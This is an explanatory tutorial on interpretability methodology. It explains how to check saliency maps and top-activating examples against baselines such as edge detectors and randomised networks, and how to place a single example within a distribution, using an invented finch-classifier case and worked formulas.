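# How to put individual examples in context in interpretability research: baselines and position in the distribution

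## Why a hand-picked image needs a comparison

Interpretability research studies what neural networks learn and why they produce the outputs they do. Much of this research is presented in pictures. A paper on an image classifier, a network that assigns each photograph to one of a fixed list of categories, may show a photograph with a coloured overlay marking the regions supposedly important to the decision, or a row of photographs that all strongly activate one unit inside the network. Someone chose each of these pictures from the many more that the same method could have produced. Putting an example in context means giving readers something to compare it with, such as the result of the same procedure without the trained network, or the results for all the other images.

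### Saliency maps and top-activating examples

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, scores each part of an input by its supposed importance to a model's output. For photographs, the scores usually appear as a heat map over the pixels.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, derived a simple version of the saliency map from the case of a linear classifier. A linear classifier computes a class score as *S*(*I*) = *w*·*I* + *b*, multiplying each pixel value in the image *I* by a weight, summing the products and adding a constant. The size of a pixel's weight is then a fair measure of how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular photograph a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. The map shows the absolute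 size of those derivatives (for a colour image, the largest across the colour channels), so a small change to a bright pixel would move the class score a lot.

A saliency map shows something narrower than "the part of the image the network used". In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that saliency methods can mark influential regions without revealing how the network represents those pixels or what it does with them across its layers. They also warn that two methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

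A top-activating example is one of the inputs in a dataset that most strongly activate a neuron or other unit. In a convolutional network, a feature map is the grid of responses that one learned filter gives across an image. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) shows the nine strongest responses to a set of validation photographs for each of a random subset of a trained network's feature maps. From these, it describes one map in the fourth layer by dog faces and another by birds' legs. The nine image patches for one map in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, until a reconstruction of the patterns behind the responses pointed to the grass in the background.

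Researchers now read the features of sparse autoencoders in much the same way. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model trained to rewrite a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, as a few active features out of many. Each feature is a learned direction, and people generally describe it by the inputs that activate it. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) call this common practice for vision models, but show that two features can respond to nearly identical images and regions while one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. They also gave a language model the top images for a feature and had it predict which of two new photographs would activate the feature more. On a dataset of North American birds, with features from the vision model DINOv3, it was correct 66.3% of the time, compared with 50% for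 guessing. When it was also shown images with low activation, its accuracy rose to 73.0%.

### From a picture to a claim

Researchers often draw conclusions from an image with little other evidence. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers that cited saliency methods for game-playing agents, programs that learn by trial and reward. In 11 of those papers they found 46 claims based on saliency maps. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also inferred what the agent had learned. Three of the 46 came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. The review covers only work on these agents up to 2019, so its proportions shouldn't be assumed to hold for image classifiers today, but the inference from bright areas to what the model is focusing on is the same.

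An example from Atrey and colleagues shows how an interpretation of a single saliency map can fail. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a well-known strategy is to open a tunnel through the wall and hit the top rows from behind. A saliency map of one frame was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues then mirrored the bricks from left to right, and in a further test also mirrored the ball and paddle. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the brightness should have moved with the tunnel, but the pattern did not persist in either test.

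An invented example will illustrate each later step of the method. A researcher trains a network to name bird species from photographs. She computes a saliency map for one photograph of a finch, sees that the brightest patch is over the beak, and publishes the picture with the caption "the network looks at the beak".

Her caption uses the present tense to make a general claim about the network, but she has only one map, from one method, for one photograph. There are two questions a reader can't answer from the picture alone.

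**Would a similar picture appear without the trained model?** A beak is small and hard-edged, and in many photographs it stands out against plain sky. An edge detector, which is an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model, would probably mark it too. So might the same saliency method applied to a randomised model, which has the same architecture but random weights, or to a model trained on shuffled labels. If the beak lights up there too, the bright patch is poor evidence of anything the network learned about finches. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that an edge detector produces pictures strikingly similar to those of some saliency methods.

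The problem extends beyond saliency and beyond 2018. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects reports that feature attribution, SAEs and several other families of methods produce plausible-looking explanations for randomly initialised networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis picked out parts of the brain that predicted the emotions on display, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number.

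A single picture can't show whether it is typical. On the next hundred finches, the brightest patch might fall on the wing or the branch. If the finch in the figure is an exception, "looks at the beak" is false as a description of what the model usually does.

Whether a map is typical and whether it depends on what the network learned are separate questions. Suppose the researcher checks the maps for a thousand photographs and finds the beak bright in nearly all of them. Her example is typical, but an untrained edge detector may highlight the beaks too. If the bright patch vanishes when she randomises the network's weights, it does depend on what the network learned, but it could still be the only such map in the whole test set.

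### Two assumptions and an inkblot

In their position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trace both gaps to a reliance on unchecked intuition. They argue that researchers too often fail to verify that a method faithfully represents meaningful properties of the model it is applied to, and that individual examples faithfully represent the phenomenon they illustrate. These two assumptions are close to the questions above about the beak caption. The first is false if the method produces the same picture with or without the trained model, and the second is false if the finch is atypical.

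A one-dimensional Gaussian distribution has most of its mass near the centre. For a standard Gaussian in *d* dimensions, when *d* is large, nearly all of the mass lies in a thin shell about √*d* from the centre. In 10,000 dimensions, a random sample is roughly 100 units from the centre and practically never near it, so the point of highest density, which is the centre itself, is unlike almost every sample.

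Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár, who imagines a neuron that responds to images of random noise. A method that generates an "optimal" input for this neuron, instead of searching a dataset for one, may produce a plain grey square, the centre of the distribution, although the images that excite the neuron in practice look like television static. The square would correctly solve the optimisation problem, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it for a typical stimulus.

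An image that accurately shows what a neuron responds to may not show what the network's output depends on. Zeiler and Fergus used a grey square to cover different parts of a photograph of a car and observed how the network's responses changed. The strongest feature map in the layer they examined responded to the text on the car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

Leavitt and Morcos also criticize visual inspection itself. A striking graphic can make researchers feel strongly that they understand something, whether or not the graphic is faithful, so visual inspection can serve as "a Rorschach test for a researcher". In a Rorschach test, people say what they see in an ambiguous inkblot, and their answers depend heavily on what they already know and expect. Someone who knows that birdwatchers tell finches apart by their bills will find it easy to read a bright patch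 near the head as a beak, even if the patch also covers the eye and half the throat.

Leavitt and Morcos write that inspection can lead to cherry-picking, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, a researcher might make maps for twenty photographs to see whether her code works. Most are blotchy, one is clean, and she puts the clean one in the paper because it shows the effect best. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each map has an independent one-in-ten chance of landing neatly on the beak for reasons unrelated to the network's training. The chance that at least one of the twenty does so is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, whatever the network has learned.

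A researcher chooses more than the photograph. Leavitt and Morcos take the term "researcher degrees of freedom" from a 2011 paper by Simmons and colleagues, who used it for the many decisions made while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to exclude and which measures to combine. With saliency maps, the researcher also chooses the method, the amount of smoothing and the colour scale. Adebayo and colleagues, for instance, display maps both by the absolute size of the scores and with separate colours for positive and negative ones, and the same numbers can give quite different impressions. Each option is defensible, but trying several and showing only the most convincing result raises the chance of a convincing picture, and the reader doesn't see the rest.

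Saliency maps and feature-map visualizations don't have to be hand-picked. Simonyan and colleagues showed saliency maps for randomly selected test images, and Zeiler and Fergus chose their feature maps at random, though the nine images they showed for each map were those that produced the strongest responses. But readers can't tell from the pictures alone whether they were hand-picked. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports a similar problem with explanations of how an input would have to change for the model's decision to change. Selected explanations could remain statistically indistinguishable from ordinary variation, even under strong assumptions about transparency. If the same is true of saliency maps, which seems likely, whoever makes the picture has to provide the context.

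### The recommendation and its condition

Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers who use individual examples to build intuition should put them in context relative to other samples. They suggest providing a meaningful baseline, such as edge detectors for saliency methods, or examining where the examples lie in the distribution over the quantities of interest.

Placing a picture in a distribution requires it to correspond to some quantifiable feature of the data or the model. To rank a finch among a thousand finches by how much "the network looks at the beak", researchers need a measure, such as the share of the map's positive scores that falls inside the beak's outline, and they must accept that this share is what the caption meant. Leavitt and Morcos attach this condition only to the distribution, since a reader can compare a heat map with an edge detector's output by eye. But they also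 advise quantifying wherever possible, and given what they write about inkblots, it would be odd to settle a dispute over one picture by comparing it with another by eye.

The recommendation is to give a baseline or a distribution, but a caption like the one about the beak needs both. A baseline helps show whether the trained model matters, and a distribution helps show whether the image is typical. The recommendation also names only one baseline, for one kind of picture, and leaves open which images belong in the distribution and what to do about a neuron.

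Leavitt and Morcos call intuition essential for building understanding and hold that, all else being equal, an intuitive method is strictly preferable to an unintuitive one. They criticise intuition that stays unverified, and they end the paper by rewriting a vague hypothesis step by step into a testable one. In tutorial slides also titled *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt (2021) add that visualisation can be extremely helpful during exploration.

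Zeiler and Fergus give a good example of this. Looking at pictures of the first two layers of an earlier network, they noticed gaps in the range of patterns that the first layer covered and artefacts in the second. They guessed at the cause, shrank the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and cut the step between filter positions from 4 to 2. Classification accuracy improved, which confirmed that the change helped without relying on anyone's judgement of the pictures.

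Researchers still make this demand. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability methods must generate falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims. Barez and colleagues recommend an evaluation protocol in which researchers specify their baselines before applying the method and then report failure cases along with favourable results.

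### Two things called a baseline

"Baseline" has two meanings in this literature, and Leavitt and Morcos use both within two paragraphs. They first object that many saliency studies lack a baseline for comparison, by which they mean a null hypothesis. They then use the word for a control image that differs from the input in one feature.

The control image has a definite job in some saliency methods. Integrated gradients, one of those that Adebayo and colleagues tested, starts from such an image, x̄, and moves in a straight line to the photograph *x*. It averages the gradient of the class score *S* along the way and multiplies the result, pixel by pixel, by the difference between the two images:

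attribution(*x*) = (*x* − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(x̄ + α(*x* − x̄))/∂*x* dα

Adebayo and colleagues call x̄ the "baseline input" and describe it as representing the absence of a feature. It is typically zero. The choice of baseline affects the map. If zero stands for black, the difference *x* − x̄ is zero wherever the photograph is black, and so is the attribution. A perfectly black crow's bill would get zero attribution even if the network relied on it heavily.

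From here on, *baseline* means only a comparison result obtained without the thing the claim is about, such as an edge detector's output or a map from a randomised model. The blank or neutral image that a method starts from is called the *reference input*, and specifying one does not give a study a baseline.

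## Stating the claim and choosing what to measure

The researcher's caption, "the network looks at the beak," could mean that the finch map is typical or that it depends on what the network learned. It could also mean only that at least one such map exists, or that her saliency method finds beaks better than a rival method. Each claim needs a different comparison.

| Type of claim | What the caption would have to say | Comparison it needs |
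|---|---|---|
| Something exists | At least one finch has a map that is brightest on the beak | How often chance alone would produce such a map |
| It is typical | Finch maps are usually brightest on the beak | The same measurement on many other finch photographs |
| It depends on what the model learned | The beak is bright because of the network's training | The same photograph run through an edge detector or a randomised model |
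| One method beats another | Method A finds the beak better than method B | Both methods on the same photographs and the same part of the network |

### What one example can establish

One map that highlights a finch's beak proves that such maps occur. One example can also refute a universal claim. If the caption said that the network always uses the beak, a single map that highlighted a branch and not the beak would refute it, provided the map accurately shows what the network used. But most captions imply "usually" rather than "always", and one counterexample is only weak evidence against a claim about what usually happens.

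Leavitt and Morcos argue that proving something exists rarely shows whether it matters to how the network functions. They consider an existence proof weak unless there is enough context to interpret it, or strong earlier evidence that the thing did not exist. They prefer causal claims, such as the finding from a study of image-generating networks that certain groups of units control whether windows or people appear in the generated picture. Finding only that some units are more active when there are windows would have been a weaker result.

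They then take a bad hypothesis about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of thing, such as curves, and improve it in steps. The very weak version is that these neurons "are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function". Nobody can test this, because it is unclear what a network would be like if the claim were false. The weak version predicts that if feature selectivity is important, researchers should find feature-selective neurons. This could turn out false, but it has no baseline. Some neurons would look selective by chance, and the hypothesis doesn't specify how many would be more than chance.

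The average version replaces "important" with "necessary to maximize test accuracy", which can be tested by silencing the selective neurons and seeing whether accuracy falls. The strong version also predicts that silencing curve neurons would reduce accuracy on images with round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It includes a competing hypothesis that the network relies on combinations of neurons. If so, removing the activity along a curve-selective combination should reduce accuracy more than silencing single neurons. Leavitt and Morcos write that this version separates necessity from sufficiency. That seems overstated, since they say earlier in the paper that silencing single neurons can't test sufficiency.

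The same steps apply to the beak caption. "The beak is central to how the network recognises finches" is untestable, and "if the beak matters, some maps will be bright there" is testable but too easy to satisfy. "If the network needs the beak, covering it will lower the finch score" specifies an experiment. A strong version would also predict that covering the beak lowers the score more than covering an equally large patch of wing, and that the drop is largest where the map is brightest on the beak. The covering needs care because a blanked-out patch can still influence a network through its shape and position (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*).

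Rao and colleagues also explain why a pair of pictures can't show that one method beats another. The result depends on which examples the researcher picked, and the methods may be explaining different amounts of the network. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the responses of the last convolutional layer, explains only the final part of the network. Most gradient methods trace the output back to the pixels, which is harder. When Rao and colleagues applied the methods at the same layers, the differences between some of them almost disappeared.

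### Measuring where a map is bright

The share of a map's positive attribution that falls inside the beak is an example of a localisation score. Rao and colleagues use such scores on grids of photographs, where the region is one cell of the grid. For any region *R*,

*L* = Σ A⁺(*p*) over the pixels *p* in *R* ÷ Σ A⁺(*p*) over all pixels

where A⁺(*p*) is the attribution of pixel *p* if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The score runs from 0 to 1. A uniform map scores exactly the region's share of the image area, so on a grid of two by two photographs it scores 0.25 for any cell.

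Suppose the researcher draws a box around the finch's beak that covers 8% of the photograph, and scores each map by the fraction of its positive attribution inside the box (all the finch numbers are invented). A uniform map would score 0.08. Her published map scores 0.62.

Beaks take up more of some photographs than others, which makes raw scores hard to compare. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) correct for this by dividing the score by the region's share of the image. They call the result enrichment, and a uniform map always has an enrichment of 1. The finch map's enrichment is 0.62 ÷ 0.08, or 7.75. However, the highest possible enrichment depends on the size of the region. It is 12.5 for a beak that fills 8% of the picture but only 4 for one that fills a quarter, so it's worth reporting the region's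 size as well.

A map with one bright pixel on the beak and nothing elsewhere would score a perfect 1. Researchers can catch this by keeping only the pixels above some threshold and comparing the resulting mask with the object's outline. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, use three such measures. Ground-truth coverage is the share of the object that the mask covers, and saliency coverage is the share of the mask that lies on the object. Intersection over union is the area the two have in common divided by the area they cover together, and it is high only if the mask covers most of the object and little else. All three depend on the threshold. Zhao and colleagues set it halfway between the map's lowest and highest values, while an earlier study they build on used one standard deviation above the mean.

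Rao and colleagues warn that scoring a saliency method against a box around the object assumes that the model uses nothing outside the box, although networks are known to use the surroundings too. If the network recognises finches partly by the branch they sit on, a faithful map will be bright on the branch and get a low localisation score. The score is therefore a doubtful measure of the method's quality. But the researcher's claim is about the beak, so for her a low score would count against the caption.

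A high score doesn't show that the prediction is right either. Chapagai and colleagues measured the enrichment of Grad-CAM maps in the chest region on X-rays from three sites, then calculated how often a correct positive finding had higher enrichment than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that enrichment doesn't help distinguish correct findings from wrong ones. For their convolutional network, the value was 0.484 at the hospital that supplied the training images, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. Much of the higher value in Hanoi came from differences in which findings the network reported and how often each was wrong. Within individual findings there, the median was 0.53.

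### Measuring whether two maps are alike

Comparing the finch map with one from a randomised model requires a measure of how alike two maps are. Adebayo and colleagues used four.

Two of them are versions of the Spearman rank correlation. It ranks the pixels of each map from lowest to highest and compares the ranks, so only the order matters and not the size of the scores. If *dᵢ* is the difference between the two ranks of pixel *i*, there are *n* pixels and no ties, then

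ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *dᵢ*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. Adebayo and colleagues calculated it on both the raw scores and their absolute values. Taking absolute values removes the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it.

This choice can change the result completely. Take two maps with six pixels each:

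- Map A: (6, −5, 4, −3, 2, −1)
- Map B: (6, 5, −4, −3, −2, 1)

Maps A and B both have absolute values (6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1), so their rank correlation is exactly 1 when signs are ignored. With the signs kept, the ranks are (6, 1, 5, 2, 4, 3) for map A and (6, 5, 1, 2, 3, 4) for map B. The rank differences are 0, −4, 4, 0, 1 and −1, and their squares add up to 34. This gives ρ = 1 − 204/210, or about 0.03, which means the signed maps are practically unrelated.

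Signs affect the localisation score too. Suppose the first two pixels are the beak. Map A has 6 of its 12 units of positive attribution there and scores 0.50, while map B has 11 of 12 and scores 0.92. If the researcher takes absolute values first, both score 11/21, or 0.52. Adebayo and colleagues found that signs also matter in real maps. For some methods, randomising the network's weights left the correlation of absolute values high, while the correlation of signed values fell to about zero. A researcher should therefore keep the signs if she claims that the beak counts as evidence *for* a finch, but absolute values are enough if she claims only that the beak has some influence.

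The other two measures are closer to what a viewer notices. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps in small matching windows. For windows *x* and *y* with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σₓᵧ, it is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + *c*₁)(2σₓᵧ + *c*₂) ÷ ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + *c*₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + *c*₂))

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. The final figure is the average over all windows, which were five pixels wide in this study. It is high when the two maps have similar brightness, contrast and patterns in the same places.

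The last measure is the correlation of gradient histograms. It divides each map into cells, here 16 by 16 pixels, and records how strongly the values change in each direction within a cell. It then calculates the Pearson correlation between the two maps' records. Because each cell pools its pixels, a slight shift of an edge should matter less than in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. Adebayo and colleagues applied SSIM and the gradient histograms only to maps of ImageNet photographs, because these measures suit natural images better than the simple digits and clothing pictures in their other datasets.

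All four cover the whole picture, so they can miss a change in a small region. If the beak's pixels, 8% of the total, had the highest ranks in one map and the lowest in the other, while all the other pixels kept their order, the Spearman correlation would still be about 0.56. For a claim about the beak, it's better to compare the two localisation scores and use whole-map similarity as a supplement.

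### Calibrating a measure

A similarity of 0.3 means little until researchers know what unrelated maps score. Adebayo and colleagues checked this with gradient maps for 50 images from the ImageNet validation set. They compared each map with a mask of random Gaussian noise and averaged the results:

| Measure | Gradient map against random mask |
|---|---|
| Spearman, signs kept | −0.00049 |
| Spearman, absolute values | 0.00032 |
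| Gradient histograms | −0.0016 |
| SSIM | 0.00027 |

Two other saliency methods and pairs of random masks also gave values near zero, although the gradient histograms reached 0.078 for masks of uniform noise.

This shows that the measures don't indicate similarity where there is none, but random noise is an easy test. Real saliency maps often share features that noise lacks, such as a bright centre and dark margins, so maps of two unrelated photographs may well score above zero. A stricter check would use the same method to map other photographs and compare those maps with the finch map. The highest score to expect also needs checking. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the maps of several noisy copies of a photograph, so two runs on the same finch will differ slightly. If they correlate at 0.9, a correlation of 0.85 with some other map is close to the practical maximum.

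Tests with people need the same kind of check. In one test, participants see some images that strongly activate a feature and some that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images contains the feature. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) shows a trial that people can solve by grouping the images by subject, even if they can't say what the feature responds to. The paper's control experiment replaces the strongly activating images with ones that carry little or no information about the feature. If the test measures only how well people understand the feature, participants' accuracy should drop to 50%.

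### Testing what people conclude from a map

Readers can misread a map even if it accurately reflects the model. Leavitt and Morcos therefore recommend that researchers check whether a method they designed to inform people does inform them.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained several networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. For each network, they replaced a different share of the correct captions with random words. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where accuracy would fall if a network had relied on the caption rather than the image. The results gave them an approximate right answer to compare with people's judgements.

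They then recruited 50 people online. Each person completed six tasks about a single network, one for each combination of three classes and two saliency methods. In each task, participants looked at four photographs with their saliency maps and rated how important the image and the caption were to the model. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even if all of the roughly 300 judgements were independent, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, so 52% is indistinguishable from chance. Participants were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

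The result covers two saliency methods and two of the trained networks, and it doesn't show whether the maps were unfaithful or people couldn't read them. Either would be a problem for a paper that relies on a picture to support its claim.

Later studies are more mixed. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that compared people who saw maps with people who had no explanation, 55% reported that the maps helped, 70% that they made no difference and 30% that they made performance worse. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes, and Müller cautions against reading too much into them. She also found that automated scores of map quality typically don't match how well people perform with the maps, so a good localisation score doesn't replace testing the maps with people.

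Small studies can leave open whether a difference is real. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts with saliency maps reached 81.7% accuracy, compared with 75% for those without, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant (*p* = 0.09).

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI instead of using a trained model, so that they could study how well people use heat maps separately from how well a method produces them. The simulated AI classified curves by whether a particular stretch contained a peak or a valley, and the heat maps overlapped with that stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, 200 participants predicted the AI's decisions from the heat maps. Their average accuracy was 69%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5%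 respectively, where chance was 50%. Even with perfect heat maps, many participants stayed near chance while others did very well. The evidence for a difference in accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, and reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. The study used curves so that people couldn't rely on visual intuition, and the results may differ for photographs. Still, a modest improvement in a localisation score may make no difference to what readers understand.

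How a map is displayed also affects whether people accept it. Zhao and colleagues showed 90 people saliency maps as heat maps, contour lines or plain masks, and asked whether the maps captured the object in a photograph. As the overlap with the object increased, people accepted heat maps and contours more readily than masks. They were also more willing to accept a map that spilled over the object's edges than one that covered too little of it. To check whether her own map misleads readers in this way, the researcher could show it to people and ask whether covering the beak or the throat would lower the finch score more. She can find the right answer by testing both on the network, and guessing would be correct half the time.

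## Comparing a saliency map with an edge detector and other baselines that ignore the model

The finch map scores 0.62 on the beak, and a uniform map would score 0.08. The uniform map is a weak baseline because it contains no information about the photograph. An edge detector's output does contain such information, so it is harder to beat.

### How a Sobel filter finds edges

The Sobel filter, which Irwin Sobel presented at Stanford in 1968, estimates how sharply the brightness changes around each pixel. It uses two 3×3 grids of fixed weights, here written row by row:

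- Change from left to right: (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2), (−1, 0, 1)
- Change from top to bottom: (−1, −2, −1), (0, 0, 0), (1, 2, 1)

For each grid, the filter multiplies the nine brightness values around a pixel by the nine weights and adds the products. This gives two numbers, *Gₓ* and *Gᵧ*, and the edge strength is √(*Gₓ*² + *Gᵧ*²).

In a patch where bright sky (9) meets a dark beak (1) along a diagonal, the rows might be (9, 9, 9), (9, 9, 1) and (9, 1, 1). The weighted sum is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12 for the right column and 9 + 18 + 9 = 36 for the left, so *Gₓ* is −24. The bottom and top rows give the same two sums, so *Gᵧ* is also −24, and the edge strength is about 33.9. A vertical boundary, with three rows of (9, 9, 1), gives 32, so the angle of the edge makes little difference. In plain sky all nine values are equal, so the weights cancel and the strength is 0.

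Doing this at every pixel produces an edge map. Its values are never negative, so the localisation score applies to it unchanged. For a fair comparison, both maps need the same crop and resolution, and the edge map needs blurring if the saliency method blurs its maps.

Her edge map of the published photograph scores 0.41, about two-thirds of the saliency map's 0.62, although the edge detector uses no information about birds (all the finch numbers are invented). She then scores both kinds of map on 500 finch photographs. The median is 0.29 for the saliency maps and 0.27 for the edge maps, a lead of 0.02 compared with 0.21 in the published example.

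The two medians can be close even when the scores differ widely on individual photographs. Suppose three saliency maps score 0.29, 0.50 and 0.10, while the edge maps of the same photographs score 0.08, 0.27 and 0.48. The medians are again 0.29 and 0.27, but the saliency map scores more than 0.2 higher on two photographs and 0.38 lower on the third. She should therefore subtract the edge score from the saliency score for each photograph and report the median and spread of the differences.

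### How closely saliency maps resemble edge maps

Adebayo and colleagues took three photographs and compared their edge maps with their saliency maps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Guided Backprop and its variants produced the saliency maps closest to the edge maps, as measured by structural similarity. These were also the methods whose maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights.

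Guided Backprop is a modified gradient. Many networks contain ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Computing an ordinary gradient means tracing the output back through the units that were active. Guided Backprop also discards every negative gradient on the way back. Its variant Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map.

Three photographs are too few to show how much the resemblance varies from one image to another. But Adebayo and colleagues also removed everything except the edges from a photograph before computing the saliency maps. For Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, the maps looked much like those of the complete photograph, which suggests that the rest of the picture had contributed little to them.

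Leavitt and Morcos point out that edges also stand out to people. A map that emphasises them therefore tends to look reasonable, whether or not it reflects the model.

### Why an untrained network can draw edges

Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a very small network. It applies one 3×3 filter across a greyscale image, passes each result through a ReLU and sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel is then the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units nearby. In an area of even brightness, all the units are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some units switch on or off and the gradient changes.

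A row of ten pixels shows this in one dimension. The first five have brightness 1 and the last five 0. With the filter (−1, 0, 1), the unit at position *i* computes *xᵢ₊₁* − *xᵢ₋₁*. Let *aᵢ* be 1 if that difference is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Pixel *j* has weight 1 in the unit on its left and −1 in the unit on its right, so its gradient is *aⱼ₋₁* − *aⱼ₊₁*.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
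|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter result | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Active (*a*) | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Gradient | – | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | – | – |

The gradient is 1, 1, −1, −1 at the four pixels around the step and 0 at pixels 3 and 8. The table omits gradients for the two pixels at each end because they lack a unit on one side. A saliency map of absolute values would show a bright band at the step, although this network was never trained.

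This example follows Adebayo and colleagues in counting a result of exactly zero as active. Common software counts it as inactive, so this step from bright to dark would not show up in the map. The reverse step, from dark to bright, would then produce −1, −1, 1, 1. A real network has many filters, so some will usually respond to each kind of step.

Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that "perhaps" a similar principle applies to networks with several layers. The derivation shows that a gradient map can contain edges even when the network is untrained, but not that every gradient map is an edge map.

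### Why multiplying by the input redraws the photograph

Integrated gradients and several other methods multiply a gradient by the input, or approximate that product. The result can look like the input image even when the gradient is meaningless. If the gradient at each pixel were a random number from a standard Gaussian distribution, the absolute attribution of a pixel with brightness *x* would average about 0.8 × |*x*|, so the map would be a speckled, slightly darker copy of the image.

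Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors instead of gradients and found that the structure of the image dominated the result, especially when most pixels were zero, as in handwritten digits on a black background. In those images, the background gets zero attribution whatever the gradient is, so the digit stands out.

For these methods, the absolute difference between the photograph and the reference input, |*x* − x̄|, is therefore a better baseline than an edge detector. It should be scored with the same beak box. With a black reference input, it would score well on a bright beak against dark leaves and badly on a dark beak against bright sky, regardless of the network.

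### Why Guided Backprop recovers part of the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why Guided Backprop maps look much cleaner than gradient maps. It begins with an untrained network that has random weights in one layer of small filters and an output layer, with a ReLU between them.

Consider a single patch of the photograph, written as a list of pixel values *y*. A random filter *w* responds to the patch if *w*·*y* is positive, which means that it happens to resemble the patch at least a little. The ReLU silences the other filters. If the filter weights have standard deviation *c*, the average contribution of a filter, counting the silent ones as zero, is

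E[*w* · 1(*w*·*y* > 0)] = (*c*/√(2π)) × *y*/‖*y*‖

The average of the filters that respond to a patch is a scaled copy of the patch, because everything in the filters that doesn't resemble the patch cancels out. Guided Backprop discards the negative weights of the output layer, so it adds up the responding filters with positive weights only. With enough filters, it recovers each patch, and the overlapping patches form an approximate copy of the photograph that is the same for every class.

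The ordinary gradient also keeps the negative output weights, which cancel the positive ones on average and leave random noise. The ten-pixel network behaved differently because all its units had the same output weight. Whether an untrained network's gradient shows edges or noise therefore depends on the architecture.

The recovery works well because convolutional filters cover only small patches. Nie and colleagues calculate that keeping the error below 0.1 takes at most about 1,000 colour filters of 3×3 pixels. In their experiments, an untrained network with 64 small filters produced a clearer picture than one with 70,000 units that each covered the whole image.

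A trained network recovers the image only partly, because its filters ignore some patches, such as uniform areas. Nie and colleagues compared Guided Backprop maps of the trained network VGG-16 with a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour. The results looked very similar at first glance, but Guided Backprop had removed some of the background that the edge detector kept. Training therefore affects these maps, even if it doesn't make them explain why the network chose one class over another.

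Nie and colleagues also computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary gradient maps differed much more between classes than the Guided Backprop maps did. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The alteration changed the gradient map substantially but left the Guided Backprop map almost the same.

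### When the network really uses edges

A network may recognise a finch by the outline of its beak. A faithful saliency map would then resemble an edge map, and rejecting it for that reason would be a mistake. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that edge detectors can highlight features that seem relevant to the prediction. They worry that an observer who sees those edges will take them as an explanation without further evidence.

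Resemblance to an edge map is therefore a reason to doubt that a saliency map is faithful, but it isn't proof. A map can also be unfaithful without resembling an edge map. For example, a map of random numbers looks nothing like an edge map, but it also ignores the model.

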